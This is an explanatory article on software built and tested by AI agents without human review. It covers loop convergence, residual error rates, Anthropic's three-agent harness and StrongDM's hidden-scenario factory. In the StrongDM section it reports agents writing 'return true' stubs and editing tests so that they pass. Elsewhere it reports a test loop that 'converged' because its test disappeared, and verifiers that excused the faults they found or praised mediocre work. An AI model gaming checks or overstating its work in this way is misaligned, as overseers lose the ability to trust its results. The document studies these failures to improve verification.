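# Software built and tested by AI agents without human review: how the loops converge and how many errors remain

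## How a build-and-test loop works and why it can stop on wrong code

In a build-and-test loop, AI agents (language models that can edit files and run programs) write code, test it and repair it until the tests pass. In the fully automatic form, one agent plans, one writes and one tests, and no person reads the code. *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026) describes this as humans staying outside the loop. Other teams keep people in the loop, where they inspect what the agents write, or on the loop, where they leave the code alone and improve the instructions and checks that steer the agents. When humans stay outside the loop, the testing agent's acceptance is the only evidence that the software works.

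### The loop on one small function

Suppose someone asks for a function that splits a restaurant bill. The planner agent expands the request into a specification, which states what the software must do. The function must take a total in cents and a number of people, and return each person's share in whole cents. The shares must add up to the total, and leftover cents go to people one at a time, starting with the first person.

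The builder, the agent that writes and repairs the code, produces a program that divides the total by the number of people and rounds the result. The verifier, the agent that checks the builder's work, then runs two tests, each with an input and its expected output. For 900 cents and three people, the program correctly returns 300, 300 and 300. For 1,000 cents and three people, it should return 334, 333 and 333, but it returns 333 three times, so one cent is missing. The verifier reports this failure to the builder.

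In the second round, the builder rounds every share down and adds the remaining cents to the first share. Both tests pass and the loop stops, but the code is still wrong. For 1,001 cents, it charges the first person 335 and the other two 333 each, while the specification requires 334, 334 and 333. The tests missed this error because neither used an amount that left two cents over after rounding down.

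The harness, the program around the models, passes files between the agents, runs the tests, and stops the loop when the verifier accepts the code or the permitted rounds run out. A loop converges when it stops because the verifier accepted the code, even if the code is wrong, as the bill-splitter was. Accepting wrong software is called a false acceptance, and rejecting correct software is a false rejection. The residual error rate is the share of accepted software that is still wrong according to some check the loop did not use. Researchers usually measure it with held-out tests, which they keep from the builder. A single held-out test with 1,001 cents would have exposed the bill-splitter's error.

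### The oracle problem

Every test needs a way to decide whether an output is correct. Software testers call this the oracle, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one the oracle problem. The bill can be checked with arithmetic. For a compiler or the layout of a web page, nobody has a list of the correct outputs for every input, and working them out by hand takes too much work.

Testers therefore use partial substitutes, which *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains in a review of 83 studies. An assertion states a condition that any output must meet, for instance that the shares add up to the total. A metamorphic relation compares two runs. For instance, adding three cents to a bill for three people should raise every share by one cent. Differential testing runs a second program on the same input and compares the outputs. The wrong bill-splitter satisfies both the assertion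 and the metamorphic relation, so only a comparison with a correct program, on a well-chosen input, would catch it.

Mughal and Bilal classify each oracle by what one would cite to defend its verdict. This may be a specification, a separate program, an earlier version, the present code, criteria that a person supplies, an obvious failure such as a crash, or only what the model learned in training. An oracle that treats the present code as correct would record 335, 333 and 333 as the right answer and report a failure only when somebody fixed the code. Just over half of the reviewed studies reach their verdicts without any specification. The reviewers rank these sources using a conceptual argument about what can justify a verdict, and they did not measure error rates. Even with a specification, a builder that writes its own tests can misread it the same way in both the code and the tests.

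### From role-play to agents that work for hours

The first systems of this kind were organized like a company. In *ChatDev* (2023), agents playing company roles design, code and test software by talking to each other. *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists ChatDev's seven roles, which include chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester. In MetaGPT, also from 2023, agents in similar roles pass requirements and designs from one to the next. *AgentCoder* (2023) uses only three agents: a programmer, a test designer, and an executor that runs the tests and returns error messages. As in the bill example, the loop stops when the code passes every generated test, and the user gets that code. These systems produced single functions and small programs.

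By 2025 developers were making more progress by running an agent repeatedly than by having agents play roles. In the Ralph technique, a script repeatedly starts an agent with an empty memory and the same prompt, and the agent does one well-defined piece of work per run. Files carry the state from one run to the next. Apache Magpie's *Spec-driven development* documents such a loop. A planning run compares the specifications with the code and lists the gaps, and each building run closes one gap on its own branch and validates the result. A person reviews each branch before publishing it.

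Andrew Ng (2026), in *Three Key Loops for Building Great Software*, writes that self-testing agents became more widespread around the end of 2025. Ng's own agent worked on a typing game for around an hour before it needed a person. It opened the game in a web browser several times to check it, which Ng had previously done by hand. Harnesses from 2026 run the cycle for several hours and build whole applications, but they use the same kind of stopping rule and can still stop on wrong code.

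### How much wrong software a loop accepts

In the simplest case, three probabilities determine the residual error rate, which is the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct, a the probability that the check accepts a correct attempt, and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Suppose p = 0.6, a = 0.95 and b = 0.2. Out of 1,000 attempts, 600 are correct and the check accepts 570 of them. The other 400 are wrong and the check accepts 80 of them. So 80 of the 650 accepted programs are wrong, about 12%.

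Now give the same builder and check a harder task, on which only 10% of attempts are right. The check accepts 95 correct programs and 180 wrong ones, and about 65% of the accepted software is wrong, although the check is exactly as good as before. In general:

wrong share = (1 − p)b / ((1 − p)b + pa)

The number of rounds does not appear in this formula. A loop reaches round five only if the check rejected the first four attempts, and that condition scales down the chance of stopping on right code and the chance of stopping on wrong code by the same factor. More rounds make it likelier that the loop accepts something. For the hard task, with p = 0.1:

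| Round limit | Stops on correct code | Stops on wrong code | Accepts nothing | Wrong share of accepted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 18.0% | 72.5% | 65% |
| 5 | 27.6% | 52.3% | 20.0% | 65% |
| 10 | 33.2% | 62.8% | 4.0% | 65% |

Going from one round to ten more than triples both correct and wrong deliveries. To bring the share of deliveries that are wrong down to 12%, as in the easier task, the check would have to accept only about 1.5% of wrong programs instead of 20%.

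The idea comes from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). They sampled programs for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, accepted those that passed its tests, and then checked the accepted programs with HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests for the same problems. One accepted function, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, also cut off their decimals. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Even with unlimited attempts, several weaker models could not match the stronger GPT-4o's results from a single attempt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact success formula behind the table. With s = pa + (1 − p)b, the probability of ending on correct code after N attempts is (pa/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N), which approaches pa/s as N grows but never exceeds it.

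Real workloads mix easy and hard tasks, and extra rounds then raise the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.1. After one round, 28% of the accepted programs are wrong, and with unlimited rounds 39% are. The easy tasks leave the loop early, so late acceptances come mostly from the hard ones. A program that first passes in round five is wrong 59% of the time. Stroebl and colleagues saw this pattern in their data. For the model Llama 3.1 8B, they put the success rate at 87% on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, with a check that accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The formula turns those values into wrong shares of about 4% and 63%. They also calculated that if the loss from a wrong delivery is four times the gain from a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison,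 even if computation is free.

Iyengar found that b depends heavily on which model writes the code, not only on the test suite. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Weaker models still deliver more wrong software because they fail more often, but a strong model's wrong programs look more like correct ones and pass the tests more easily. A team that switches to a stronger model therefore has to measure b again.

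### Repairs are not fresh attempts

The formula assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. In a real loop, the builder sees the failure message and edits its existing program, which can help or hurt. In the bill example, the message about the missing cent led to a better program, so p rose between rounds. The improvement can be large. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), a model translates plain descriptions into SysML v2, a formal language for describing engineered systems, and a checker returns the errors it finds. The checker accepted 51% of the translations on the first try and all of them by the seventh repair. But acceptance means only that the checker found no errors, and a well-formed translation can still describe the wrong system.

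Even a mathematical proof that the loop converges does not guarantee correct code. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) models the loop as a chain of four stages, each of which succeeds with probability δ per try, and proves that the loop eventually reaches a final state named "Verified". Each stage takes 1/δ tries on average, so the bound on the average total is 4/δ. This bound covers only how soon the check will pass. How much a pass is worth depends on the quality of the check, which the model takes as given.

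Repair can also break correct code. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds two probabilities to the usual pair of checking errors: α, the probability that a repair fixes a wrong solution, and β, the probability that it breaks a correct one. If every round triggers a repair, a correct share Q becomes Q(1 − β) + (1 − Q)α in the next round. Over many rounds it settles at α/(α + β), regardless of its starting value. If repair fixes 30% of wrong solutions and breaks 10% of correct ones, the correct share settles at 75%, even if it started at 90%.

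In their stress tests on school arithmetic problems, which used a small model and deliberately mismatched prompts, five compulsory rounds of repair cut the share of correct answers from 70% to 12%. Independent resampling caused no comparable drop in a related run, so the damage came from repeatedly rewriting the same answer. A build-and-test loop is less exposed to this damage because it stops repairing once the check accepts the code, so it rewrites correct code only after a false rejection. In the same stress test, stopping once most of the verifier's votes were favourable left 69% of answers correct, compared with 70% without any repair. Under favourable conditions, five rounds of repair raised the correct share from 74% to 88%. In their model, the acceptance rate can rise while the correct share falls if the check's error rates drift.

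A builder that learns from each rejection is also, in effect, searching for whatever the check will accept. A check that is reliable on isolated programs can therefore accumulate false acceptances as the builder adapts to it. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026) start from this problem in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* and propose a stopping rule that keeps the chance of a wrong first acceptance below a chosen level, however the builder adapts. The rule needs a record of past runs in which a better, more resource-intensive check has already established whether the output was correct. The researchers tested the rule on synthetic data and protein design, so its value for software is still unknown.

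Asking the verifier again is a weak remedy because its errors are not independent either. In Iyengar's data on mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. On a set of science questions, a majority vote over nine judgments helped, so the benefit depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes.

### One mistaken test

False rejections do the most damage when the builder cannot try again. Iyengar found that, with one attempt per task at fixing bugs in existing software, filtering the results through a model judge cut the share of fixed bugs from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge threw out correct fixes. With more attempts, a random false rejection does little damage, but retrying doesn't help if the judge rejects the same correct fix every time.

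Suppose the bill-splitter's verifier writes a test that expects 333, 333 and 334 for the 1,000-cent bill, with the extra cent going to the last person. A correct program returns 334, 333 and 333 and fails every round, because the test does not change. The loop may run out of rounds, or the builder may move the extra cent to the last person and pass the test, which stops the loop on wrong code. In the formula, a is now zero, so the term pa drops out and the wrong share is 100% for every value of p.

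The same average, a = 0.95, can describe either a check that rejects one correct program in twenty at random or a set of tasks in which one check in twenty can never accept correct code. With p = 0.6 and b = 0.2, both give a wrong share of 12% after one round. With random errors, the share stays at 12% in later rounds. With broken checks, it rises towards 16%, because tasks with a broken check can leave the loop only with wrong code.

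When models write the checks, some checks reject every correct solution, a possibility that Stroebl and colleagues mentioned but doubted occurs in practice. *VerifierBench* (2026) had models write programs to judge other agents' work, and found that programs that rejected everything accounted for 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections. On 33 command-line tasks, *Veritas* (2026) found that model-written checks accepted only 30% to 52% of the solutions that the official tests accept, counting a missing verdict as an error. People who audit their checks also find more wrong rejections than wrong acceptances. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in one suite, of which 24 caused good work to fail and 2 let bad work pass.

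Even when few tests are wrong, many suites can contain a wrong one, and a single wrong test can make a correct program fail. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked models to write ten tests for each of a set of simple problems. About 90% of GPT-4o's expected outputs were right, but only 59% of its suites were free of mistakes. When the models repaired their programs against their own tests, they often made the results worse. By the benchmark's tests, 94.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programs were correct at the start and 87.2% after two rounds of repair, while two rounds against correct tests raised the share to 97.6%. On harder competition problems, GPT-4o gained about three points from its own tests, as long as it was told only that a program had failed and not which output the test expected. More of its programs for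 those problems were wrong, so a failed test more often reflected a real error.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones write far fewer mistaken tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) found that 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifier's tests were mistaken, on three small services that a recent model had built correctly every time. Even so, in the condition with the fullest testing, a rule that released software only if every test passed would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. The researchers' own harness also caused false failures. It called every test without its arguments, so 282 valid tests failed on any program, and the researchers discovered this only after the runs.

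Besides ending in wrong code or reaching the round limit, a loop can escape the trap if the test is removed or if the builder is allowed to dispute it. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes agents that repaired failing tests with up to 16 retries. Three of 10 groups of scenarios never converged, and one scenario "converged" at the seventh retry because the test case was gone. In Sion and April's study, a builder could refuse a reported failure that contradicted the specification. One builder correctly answered that the failures came from the way the tests were being called, and left its code unchanged. No correct program in the study became wrong because of a mistaken test, but the same permission would also let a builder reject a valid test.

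## Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator: whole applications from one sentence

A one-sentence request for a whole application leaves almost everything open, unlike the bill-splitter's specification, which gave every input one right answer. Somebody has to decide what the software should do before anyone can test it. In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026), which describes a harness in which agents make those decisions too. Its three agents turn a request of one to four sentences into a working web application over several hours. Rajasekaran, a member of Anthropic's Labs team, calls the builder the generator and the verifier the evaluator.

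Anthropic's earlier harness had one agent list the features and another build them one at a time. The applications often looked impressive but had bugs that showed up when people used them. Agents also tended to praise their own work, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The new harness therefore has a separate agent judge the work.

### What each agent receives and produces

The planner turns the user's request into a specification. One request was for a 2D retro game maker with features including a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images that move around the screen), behaviours for the game's characters and objects, and a mode for playing the result. The planner named the product RetroForge and expanded the request into 16 features over ten blocks of work called sprints. It added animation, sound effects, links for sharing finished games, and an AI assistant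 for designing levels. Rajasekaran had told it to be ambitious and to look for places where AI features would fit.

The opening of this specification, which Rajasekaran prints in an appendix, shows how much the planner added to the request. Users can duplicate a project, must confirm before deleting one, and see each project as a card with its name, a small picture and the date of the last change. Background tiles can measure 8, 16 or 32 pixels. The loop then checks the software against this specification, which no person wrote or approved. If the planner misunderstands the request, the application can match the specification perfectly and still not be what the user wanted.

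Rajasekaran told the planner to describe the product and the broad technical design but leave out the technical details. A mistaken detail would affect everything built later. If the planner had specified a database that stores only one level per game, for example, the level editor, play mode and sharing feature would all have been built on that layout before any agent tried to make a second level. In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) recall that the first agent in Anthropic's earlier system could list hundreds of features, which forced later sessions to carry out its mistaken design decisions.

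But a broad specification is hard to test. The verifier cannot tell from "Users can edit levels" what to click or what should happen next. So the builder and the verifier negotiate a "sprint contract" before each sprint. The builder writes a file listing what it will build and the tests that would show it works. The verifier objects to excessive scope, weak tests or missing edge cases. They answer each other in text files, and the builder starts writing code only once they agree. The contract for the third sprint, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria. One criterion for the game maker was that dragging the rectangle tool across an area fills it with the selected tile.

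The contract defines what counts as finished before any code is written, so the criteria aren't chosen to excuse existing code. But both negotiators ran on the same model, and they can agree on criteria that miss what the user cares about. They can also fail to agree. *Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice* (2026) reports a similar negotiation in another framework on five tasks. Three plans passed in the first round, and one passed in the second after the reviewer noticed a missing step. The agents still hadn't agreed on the fifth, a dashboard, after three rounds, and the harness went ahead with it anyway.

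Once the contract is in place, the builder writes the code, checks its own work and hands it over. The verifier uses the running application through Playwright, a tool that lets a program control a web browser. It clicks through the pages as a user would, sends requests directly to the server and inspects the database. Then it grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score is below the minimum for that criterion, the sprint fails, and the builder receives a detailed critique and tries again.

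The verifier does not see the builder's reasoning. Prabaker and Wilson report that their team tried sharing the builder's records with the verifier but preferred not to, because the verifier could adopt the builder's mistaken confidence.

### One agent against three

Rajasekaran gave the game-maker request to a single agent and to the full harness, both running Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200.

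The single agent's application looked right at first, although its panels wasted much of the screen. In play mode, the characters appeared but did not respond to the keyboard. The code connecting the characters' definitions to the running game was broken, and nothing on the screen indicated the cause.

In the harness's version, Rajasekaran could move a character and play the game, but the character sank into a platform after jumping onto it, and a level designed by the built-in assistant contained a wall too high to jump over. As in the single agent's version, nothing in the interface indicated that users had to create sprites and characters before they could fill a level.

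The article lists three of the bugs that the verifier reported along the way:

- The rectangle tool placed tiles only where the drag started and ended. The code for filling the area existed, but releasing the mouse button did not trigger it properly.
- The delete key did not remove a character's starting point from a level. The code required two variables to be set, and clicking on the starting point set only one.
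- Changing the order of animation frames returned an error. The server mistook the word "reorder" in the web address for a frame number, because the builder had defined the rule for frame numbers first.

In all three cases the builder had written code for the feature, so each feature could look finished until someone used it. Prabaker and Wilson add that the frame-order bug had passed the unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately.

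The comparison cannot show which part of the harness made the game playable, because Rajasekaran ran each arrangement only once on this request and the two runs differed in the planner, the contracts, the verifier and the money spent. Rajasekaran does not report comparing the harness with the best of 22 single-agent runs, which the same $200 would have paid for. The person who designed the harness also judged both applications. Rajasekaran does not report how many of the contract criteria failed at first, and used no held-out tests on the finished software. The residual error rate is therefore unknown, though the faults found by playing the game show that it was above zero.

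### Making the verifier stricter

The verifier was lenient even though it was separate from the builder. Rajasekaran describes Claude without special instructions as "a poor QA agent" (tester). In early runs it found real faults, reasoned that they did not matter much, and approved the work. It also tested the obvious uses of a feature and neglected unusual ones. More thorough testing can catch bugs the verifier missed, but it does not stop the verifier from excusing bugs it has found.

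Rajasekaran read the verifier's logs, looked for verdicts that differed from a person's judgment, and rewrote its instructions to correct those verdicts. After several rounds the grading seemed reasonable to Rajasekaran, who found tuning the verifier much easier than making a builder critical of its own work. The verifier still missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features that it had not tested thoroughly.

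The tuned verifier is in effect a written approximation of Rajasekaran's judgment. Its approval suggests that Rajasekaran would probably approve too, at least for the kinds of faults that turned up in the logs. Estimating how often it accepts wrong software (b in the formula for the wrong share) would require giving it applications with known faults and counting how many it approves, and Rajasekaran does not report such a count.

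A separate study, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), measured the effect of rewriting a model judge's instructions. With better instructions, the judge picked the best of several candidate programs in 67.4% of cases, up from 57.9%, but it still chose wrongly about a third of the time.

An open-source project called Harnessa tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings in March 2026 on five much smaller tasks, using the older Claude Sonnet 4. The verifier accepted the single agent's work on three tasks and the three agents' work on four. With roughly one run per arrangement, a difference of one task is weak evidence, and the verdicts were unreliable. On one task, both arrangements produced code that passed only 11 of 22 tests, but the verifier scored each 8 out of 10 for functionality and accepted both. In another run, the builder fixed the bug and all 14 tests passed, but the harness recorded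 a failure because it could not read the format of the verifier's verdict.

### Design scores that rise and then level off

The scoring method came from Rajasekaran's earlier experiment with web page design. The verifier opened each page in a browser, took screenshots and scored four qualities: whether the design formed a coherent whole, whether it was original, whether details such as spacing and contrast were handled competently, and whether people could use the page. Originality and coherence counted most, because Claude already did well on the other two. Rajasekaran gave the verifier examples with detailed scores so that its scores would be closer to a person's.

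The builder went through 5 to 15 versions of each page, which could take four hours. After each critique, it could refine the design or start over. For a Dutch art museum, it had a polished dark page by the ninth version. In the tenth, it discarded that design and built a three-dimensional room with paintings on the walls and doorways leading to other galleries.

Scores generally rose over the rounds and then levelled off, with room for improvement left. The pages also tended to grow more complicated as the builder responded to criticism with more ambitious designs, and Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. A harness that delivers the last version can therefore deliver a worse version than one it already had. Keeping every version avoids this, but then someone has to choose between them, and the verifier's scores do not always match a person's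 preference.

Part of the improvement came from the grading criteria rather than the loop. Both agents received the criteria, and even the first version, made before any criticism, was noticeably better than what Claude produced without them. Stating in the criteria that the best designs were of "museum quality" also made the pages resemble each other. A builder that knows the criteria can aim directly at them, so a high score is weaker evidence of quality in anything the criteria leave out.

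Prabaker and Wilson consider the scores useful for tracking progress within one product, but not very comparable across products or runs. A game maker and a music program with the same score may not be equally good.

### Fewer checks with a stronger model

Every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) also points out that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. For example, the earlier harness kept restarting its builder with an empty memory because Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish as it neared the limit on how much text it could process at once. Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, so Rajasekaran dropped the restarts.

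Rajasekaran then tried removing many parts at once, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. After that, Rajasekaran removed one part at a time. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and had the verifier check the application only after a complete build. Rajasekaran kept the planner because, without it, the builder started coding immediately and produced an application with fewer features.

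The test of this simpler harness was a one-sentence request for a digital audio workstation, a program for composing, recording and mixing music, that runs in a web browser. The run took 3 hours and 50 minutes and cost $124.70:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First check | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
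| Second check | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third check | 9.6 min | $4.06 |

The three checks together cost about $10, or 8% of the total. The repairs after the first two cost another $43, so most of the expense of using a verifier came from acting on its reports.

In its first check, the evaluator praised the application's design, AI assistant and server, but found that several central features were display-only. Users could not drag audio clips along the timeline. The instruments had no panels with knobs or drum pads, and the sound effects had no graphical controls. The specification explicitly required all of these features, and the generator had tested the application before handing it over.

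In the second check, after another hour of building, the verifier found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything from the microphone. Users could not split a piece of sound or change its length by dragging its edge, and the effects had numeric sliders instead of curves. The builder then worked for another eleven minutes, and the verifier checked the application a third time. Rajasekaran does not report the result, so it is unclear whether the loop converged or stopped with known gaps.

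The finished program had a working timeline, mixer and playback controls. Rajasekaran made a short piece of music with it by instructing its built-in assistant, which set the tempo, wrote a melody and added drums. Prabaker and Wilson report that listeners judged the program well developed and the music poor. Claude cannot hear, so the verifier could confirm that the controls worked but could not judge whether the music sounded good.

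Rajasekaran concluded that the verifier is worth its cost only when the builder cannot reliably do the task alone. Most of the game maker was close to the limit of what Opus 4.5 could reliably build alone. Opus 4.6 no longer needed a verifier for many tasks that had required one, though it still helped with the hardest parts.

The formula for the wrong share shows why. The check in the earlier example accepts 95% of correct work and 20% of wrong work. If the builder gets 98% of features right instead of 60%, this check reduces the wrong share only from 2% to 0.4%. Out of 1,000 features, it rejects 16 wrong ones and 49 correct ones, so three out of four repair requests concern code that was already right. These figures are illustrative, and a stronger builder's mistakes may also be harder to detect. Without measured error rates, a team has to rely on experience to decide which tasks still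 need a verifier.

Other experiments show a similar shift. Sion and April's builder already wrote correct programs, so they had to plant faults in them to compare verifiers. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) compared four models on existing coding benchmarks and found that planning made weaker models more accurate but mainly reduced the cost for stronger ones. Those benchmarks supply the task description, whereas Rajasekaran's planner also decides what the application should contain, which may be why it remained useful with a stronger model.

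Anthropic has since turned the separate verifier into a product. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a feature called "outcomes", in which a user writes the success criteria and a grader that does not see the agent's reasoning sends the work back until it meets them. In Anthropic's own tests, this raised the task success rate by up to 10 percentage points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. With outcomes, a person defines success, whereas in the game-maker run the agents wrote both the specification and the contracts.

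Prabaker and Wilson recommend the complete three-agent system mainly for new projects, because the verifier's criteria for an existing product would have to include that product's technologies and design conventions. When asked about production use, Prabaker named no internal tool that the harness had built from start to finish, but described teams using parts of it, such as having one agent write a bug fix and another evaluate it.

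## StrongDM's software factory: hidden scenarios and simulated services

In Anthropic's harness, the builder helped write the contract that the verifier later used to test the builder's work. StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to companies' databases and other systems, instead hid the acceptance criteria from the builder. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes the method, which a team of three had been developing since July 2025. The team's rules forbade people to write or review code. People decide what the software should do and which situations it must handle, and agents do the rest. McCarthy, then StrongDM's chief technology officer, also suggested spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use.

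The second rule is surprising given what the software does. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) reports that it helped manage users' permissions across several connected services. A mistake in software like this can let the wrong person into a payroll system, and under the team's rules nobody would have read the faulty code. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, visited the team in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations.

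### How the agents got past ordinary tests

The team made little progress until it added tests. The agents then began to take shortcuts, such as McCarthy's example of a function that contains only `return true`. Suppose a function decides whether an employee may open a file, and its only test checks that someone in finance can open the budget. If the function always returns true, it passes this test but lets every employee open every file.

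A second test, with a person who should be refused, would catch this. But the tests were part of the codebase, so the agents could edit them. If the code wrongly refuses the finance employee, an agent can repair the code or change the test to expect a refusal. Either change makes the tests pass, and a team that doesn't read the code won't notice which one the agent made.

StrongDM therefore replaced many of its tests with scenarios, which are stories that follow a user through the whole product. For example, a new employee asks for the budget file, a manager approves, the employee opens it, and after moving to another department, the employee can no longer open it. `return true` fails at the last step. The team often kept its scenarios outside the codebase, where the builder could not read or rewrite them. Willison compares this to hiring an outside testing team, which is expensive but works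 well. McCarthy's article shows a screen for curating "synthetic" scenarios, which suggests that models drafted at least some of them and people chose among the drafts.

### What a satisfaction score hides

Much of StrongDM's software itself contains AI agents, so the same request can produce different results each time, and one passing run is weak evidence that the program works. The team therefore ran the scenarios many times and had a model judge the results. The team called the score "satisfaction", which McCarthy defines as the share of all observed runs, across all scenarios, that probably satisfy the user.

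Suppose the harness runs each of 50 scenarios 20 times and the judge approves 980 of the 1,000 runs, so satisfaction is 98%. The 20 failures might be confusing messages scattered over many scenarios. Or they might be all 20 runs of one scenario, in which a contractor leaves the company and the software never removes their access to its files. The score is the same in both cases because every run counts equally. Reporting a score for each scenario would expose the access failure. A team could also set a rule outside the average, such as rejecting any version that lets someone keep access after leaving, even once.

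Rare failures may not appear in the score. Suppose the software fails to remove access in one departure out of 2,000 because two administrators changed the same account at the same time. Even if all 1,000 runs included a departure and such coincidences were as common as in real use, the chance of seeing no failure would be 0.9995^1000, or about 61%. It would take about 6,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. StrongDM says it can run thousands of scenarios an hour, so 6,000 runs are feasible. But if every scenario involves only one administrator, more runs won't trigger the fault.

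The judge can also approve a run in which the failure did occur, because it estimates whether the user would be satisfied. A user who gets access to off-limits files may be satisfied, but the company is harmed, and it takes no part in the conversation. An ordinary assertion that checks the list of permissions after each run would be a better test for this kind of fault.

The score also does not directly show an error rate. If the judge approves 95% of good runs and 20% of bad ones, as in the earlier examples, flawless software scores 95%, and software that works in 90% of runs scores 87.5%. McCarthy reports neither the judge's error rates nor the score at which the team considers software ready.

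### Copies of Okta and Slack

StrongDM's software has to work with outside services such as Okta, which companies use to manage employees' sign-ins, and Slack, a messaging program. Thousands of test runs an hour against the real services would exceed their request limits, look like an attack and cost money. The team therefore had agents build working copies of six services: Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. McCarthy calls the collection the Digital Twin Universe. The team can also use the copies to simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service.

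As Willison understood the process, the team gave an agent the complete public documentation of a service's API, which defines the requests that other programs can send to the service. The agent wrote a program that answered those requests, and could then add a simplified user interface. One screenshot shows simulated employees introducing themselves in the imitation Slack.

A mistake in a copy affects every scenario that uses it. Suppose a real service confirms at once that it has removed a user, but takes five minutes to close the user's open sessions. The documentation does not mention the delay, so the copy closes them immediately. StrongDM's software reports "access removed" as soon as it receives the confirmation. Every scenario passes, but in real use a dismissed employee can keep reading files for five minutes. If the builder reads the documentation the same way as the agent that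 made the copy, the software will match the copy even where both are wrong. In *Software factories and the agentic moment*, the Hacker News discussion of McCarthy's article, one commenter objected that the copies only move the problem back a layer, since testing against a wrong copy gives wrong results.

Jay Taylor, who created the copies, used a check that does not depend on how the agents read the documentation. Many services have public client libraries, ready-made code for communicating with them. Willison reports that Taylor aimed to make the copies fully compatible with the most popular of these libraries. Developers use them with the real services every day, so if a library fails on a copy, the copy is probably wrong. For instance, if the copy labels a field "user" where the real service labels it "id", the library cannot find the value it needs. But libraries mainly deal with the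 form of requests and replies. In the delayed-removal example, the library would receive a valid confirmation from both the copy and the real service, so it would not reveal the difference.

Finding such differences requires trying the same actions on the copy and the live service. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* describes how the team compares each copy with the live service until it stops finding differences in behaviour. The comparison would reveal the delay if someone tried to open a file right after the removal. It cannot cover failures too dangerous to cause in the live service, though testing those was one reason for building the copies. The services also keep changing, so a copy that once matched may become wrong unless the team repeats the comparison.

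### How hidden scenarios lose their independence

McCarthy likens the scenarios to a holdout set in machine learning, the data that researchers keep out of training so they can measure a model's performance fairly. According to StrongDM's *Core Philosophy*, the loop feeds a sample of the software's output back in as input and runs until the hidden scenarios pass and keep passing. Unlike a holdout set, the scenarios therefore determine when the loop stops, and their failures can guide the repairs.

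The builder can learn from a scenario without reading it. A report that a contractor could still open the shared drive after leaving reveals most of the scenario. Even a score alone helps over many rounds, because the builder can keep the changes that raise it and undo the others.

Suppose the software can meet 1,000 different situations and handles 900 of them correctly. The hidden scenarios cover 50 of the 1,000, chosen at random, and 45 pass. This first score, 90%, is a good estimate of the software's overall success rate. The builder then receives reports on the five failures and fixes only those five. The score rises to 100% and the loop stops. But the software now handles 905 situations, so its true success rate has risen from 90% to 90.5%.

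The repairs may be broader than that. If the builder finds a cause that the five failures share with 60 others, the true rate rises to 96.5%. The hidden score is 100% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the repairs were narrow or broad. A second hidden set could show this, as long as nobody reports its failures to the builder. Once the builder has used that set to make repairs, the team needs a new one. McCarthy describes no second set, so a perfect score from StrongDM's loop could hide a gap of the kind that researchers have measured in other systems.

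### Who answers for code that nobody has read

Two days after McCarthy's article appeared, Stanford Law School published a critical response, *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* Its technical objection is that the same class of technology writes the code and decides whether it works. A person who tests a colleague's program finds errors because they bring different assumptions and make different mistakes. Those differences shrink when one model does both jobs. If the builder and the judge have the same blind spot, adding more scenarios may not reveal it.

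StrongDM partly addresses this by using different models to write and criticize code. StrongDM's *AI Weather Report* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex as the team's default for writing code in February 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus as its preferred model for criticizing the code and coordinating the testing. But the team also preferred GPT-5.3-Codex for security review, where a shared blind spot would do the most damage in an access-control product. Using different models is also only a partial remedy, since the judges in Iyengar's experiments often accepted the same wrong answers.

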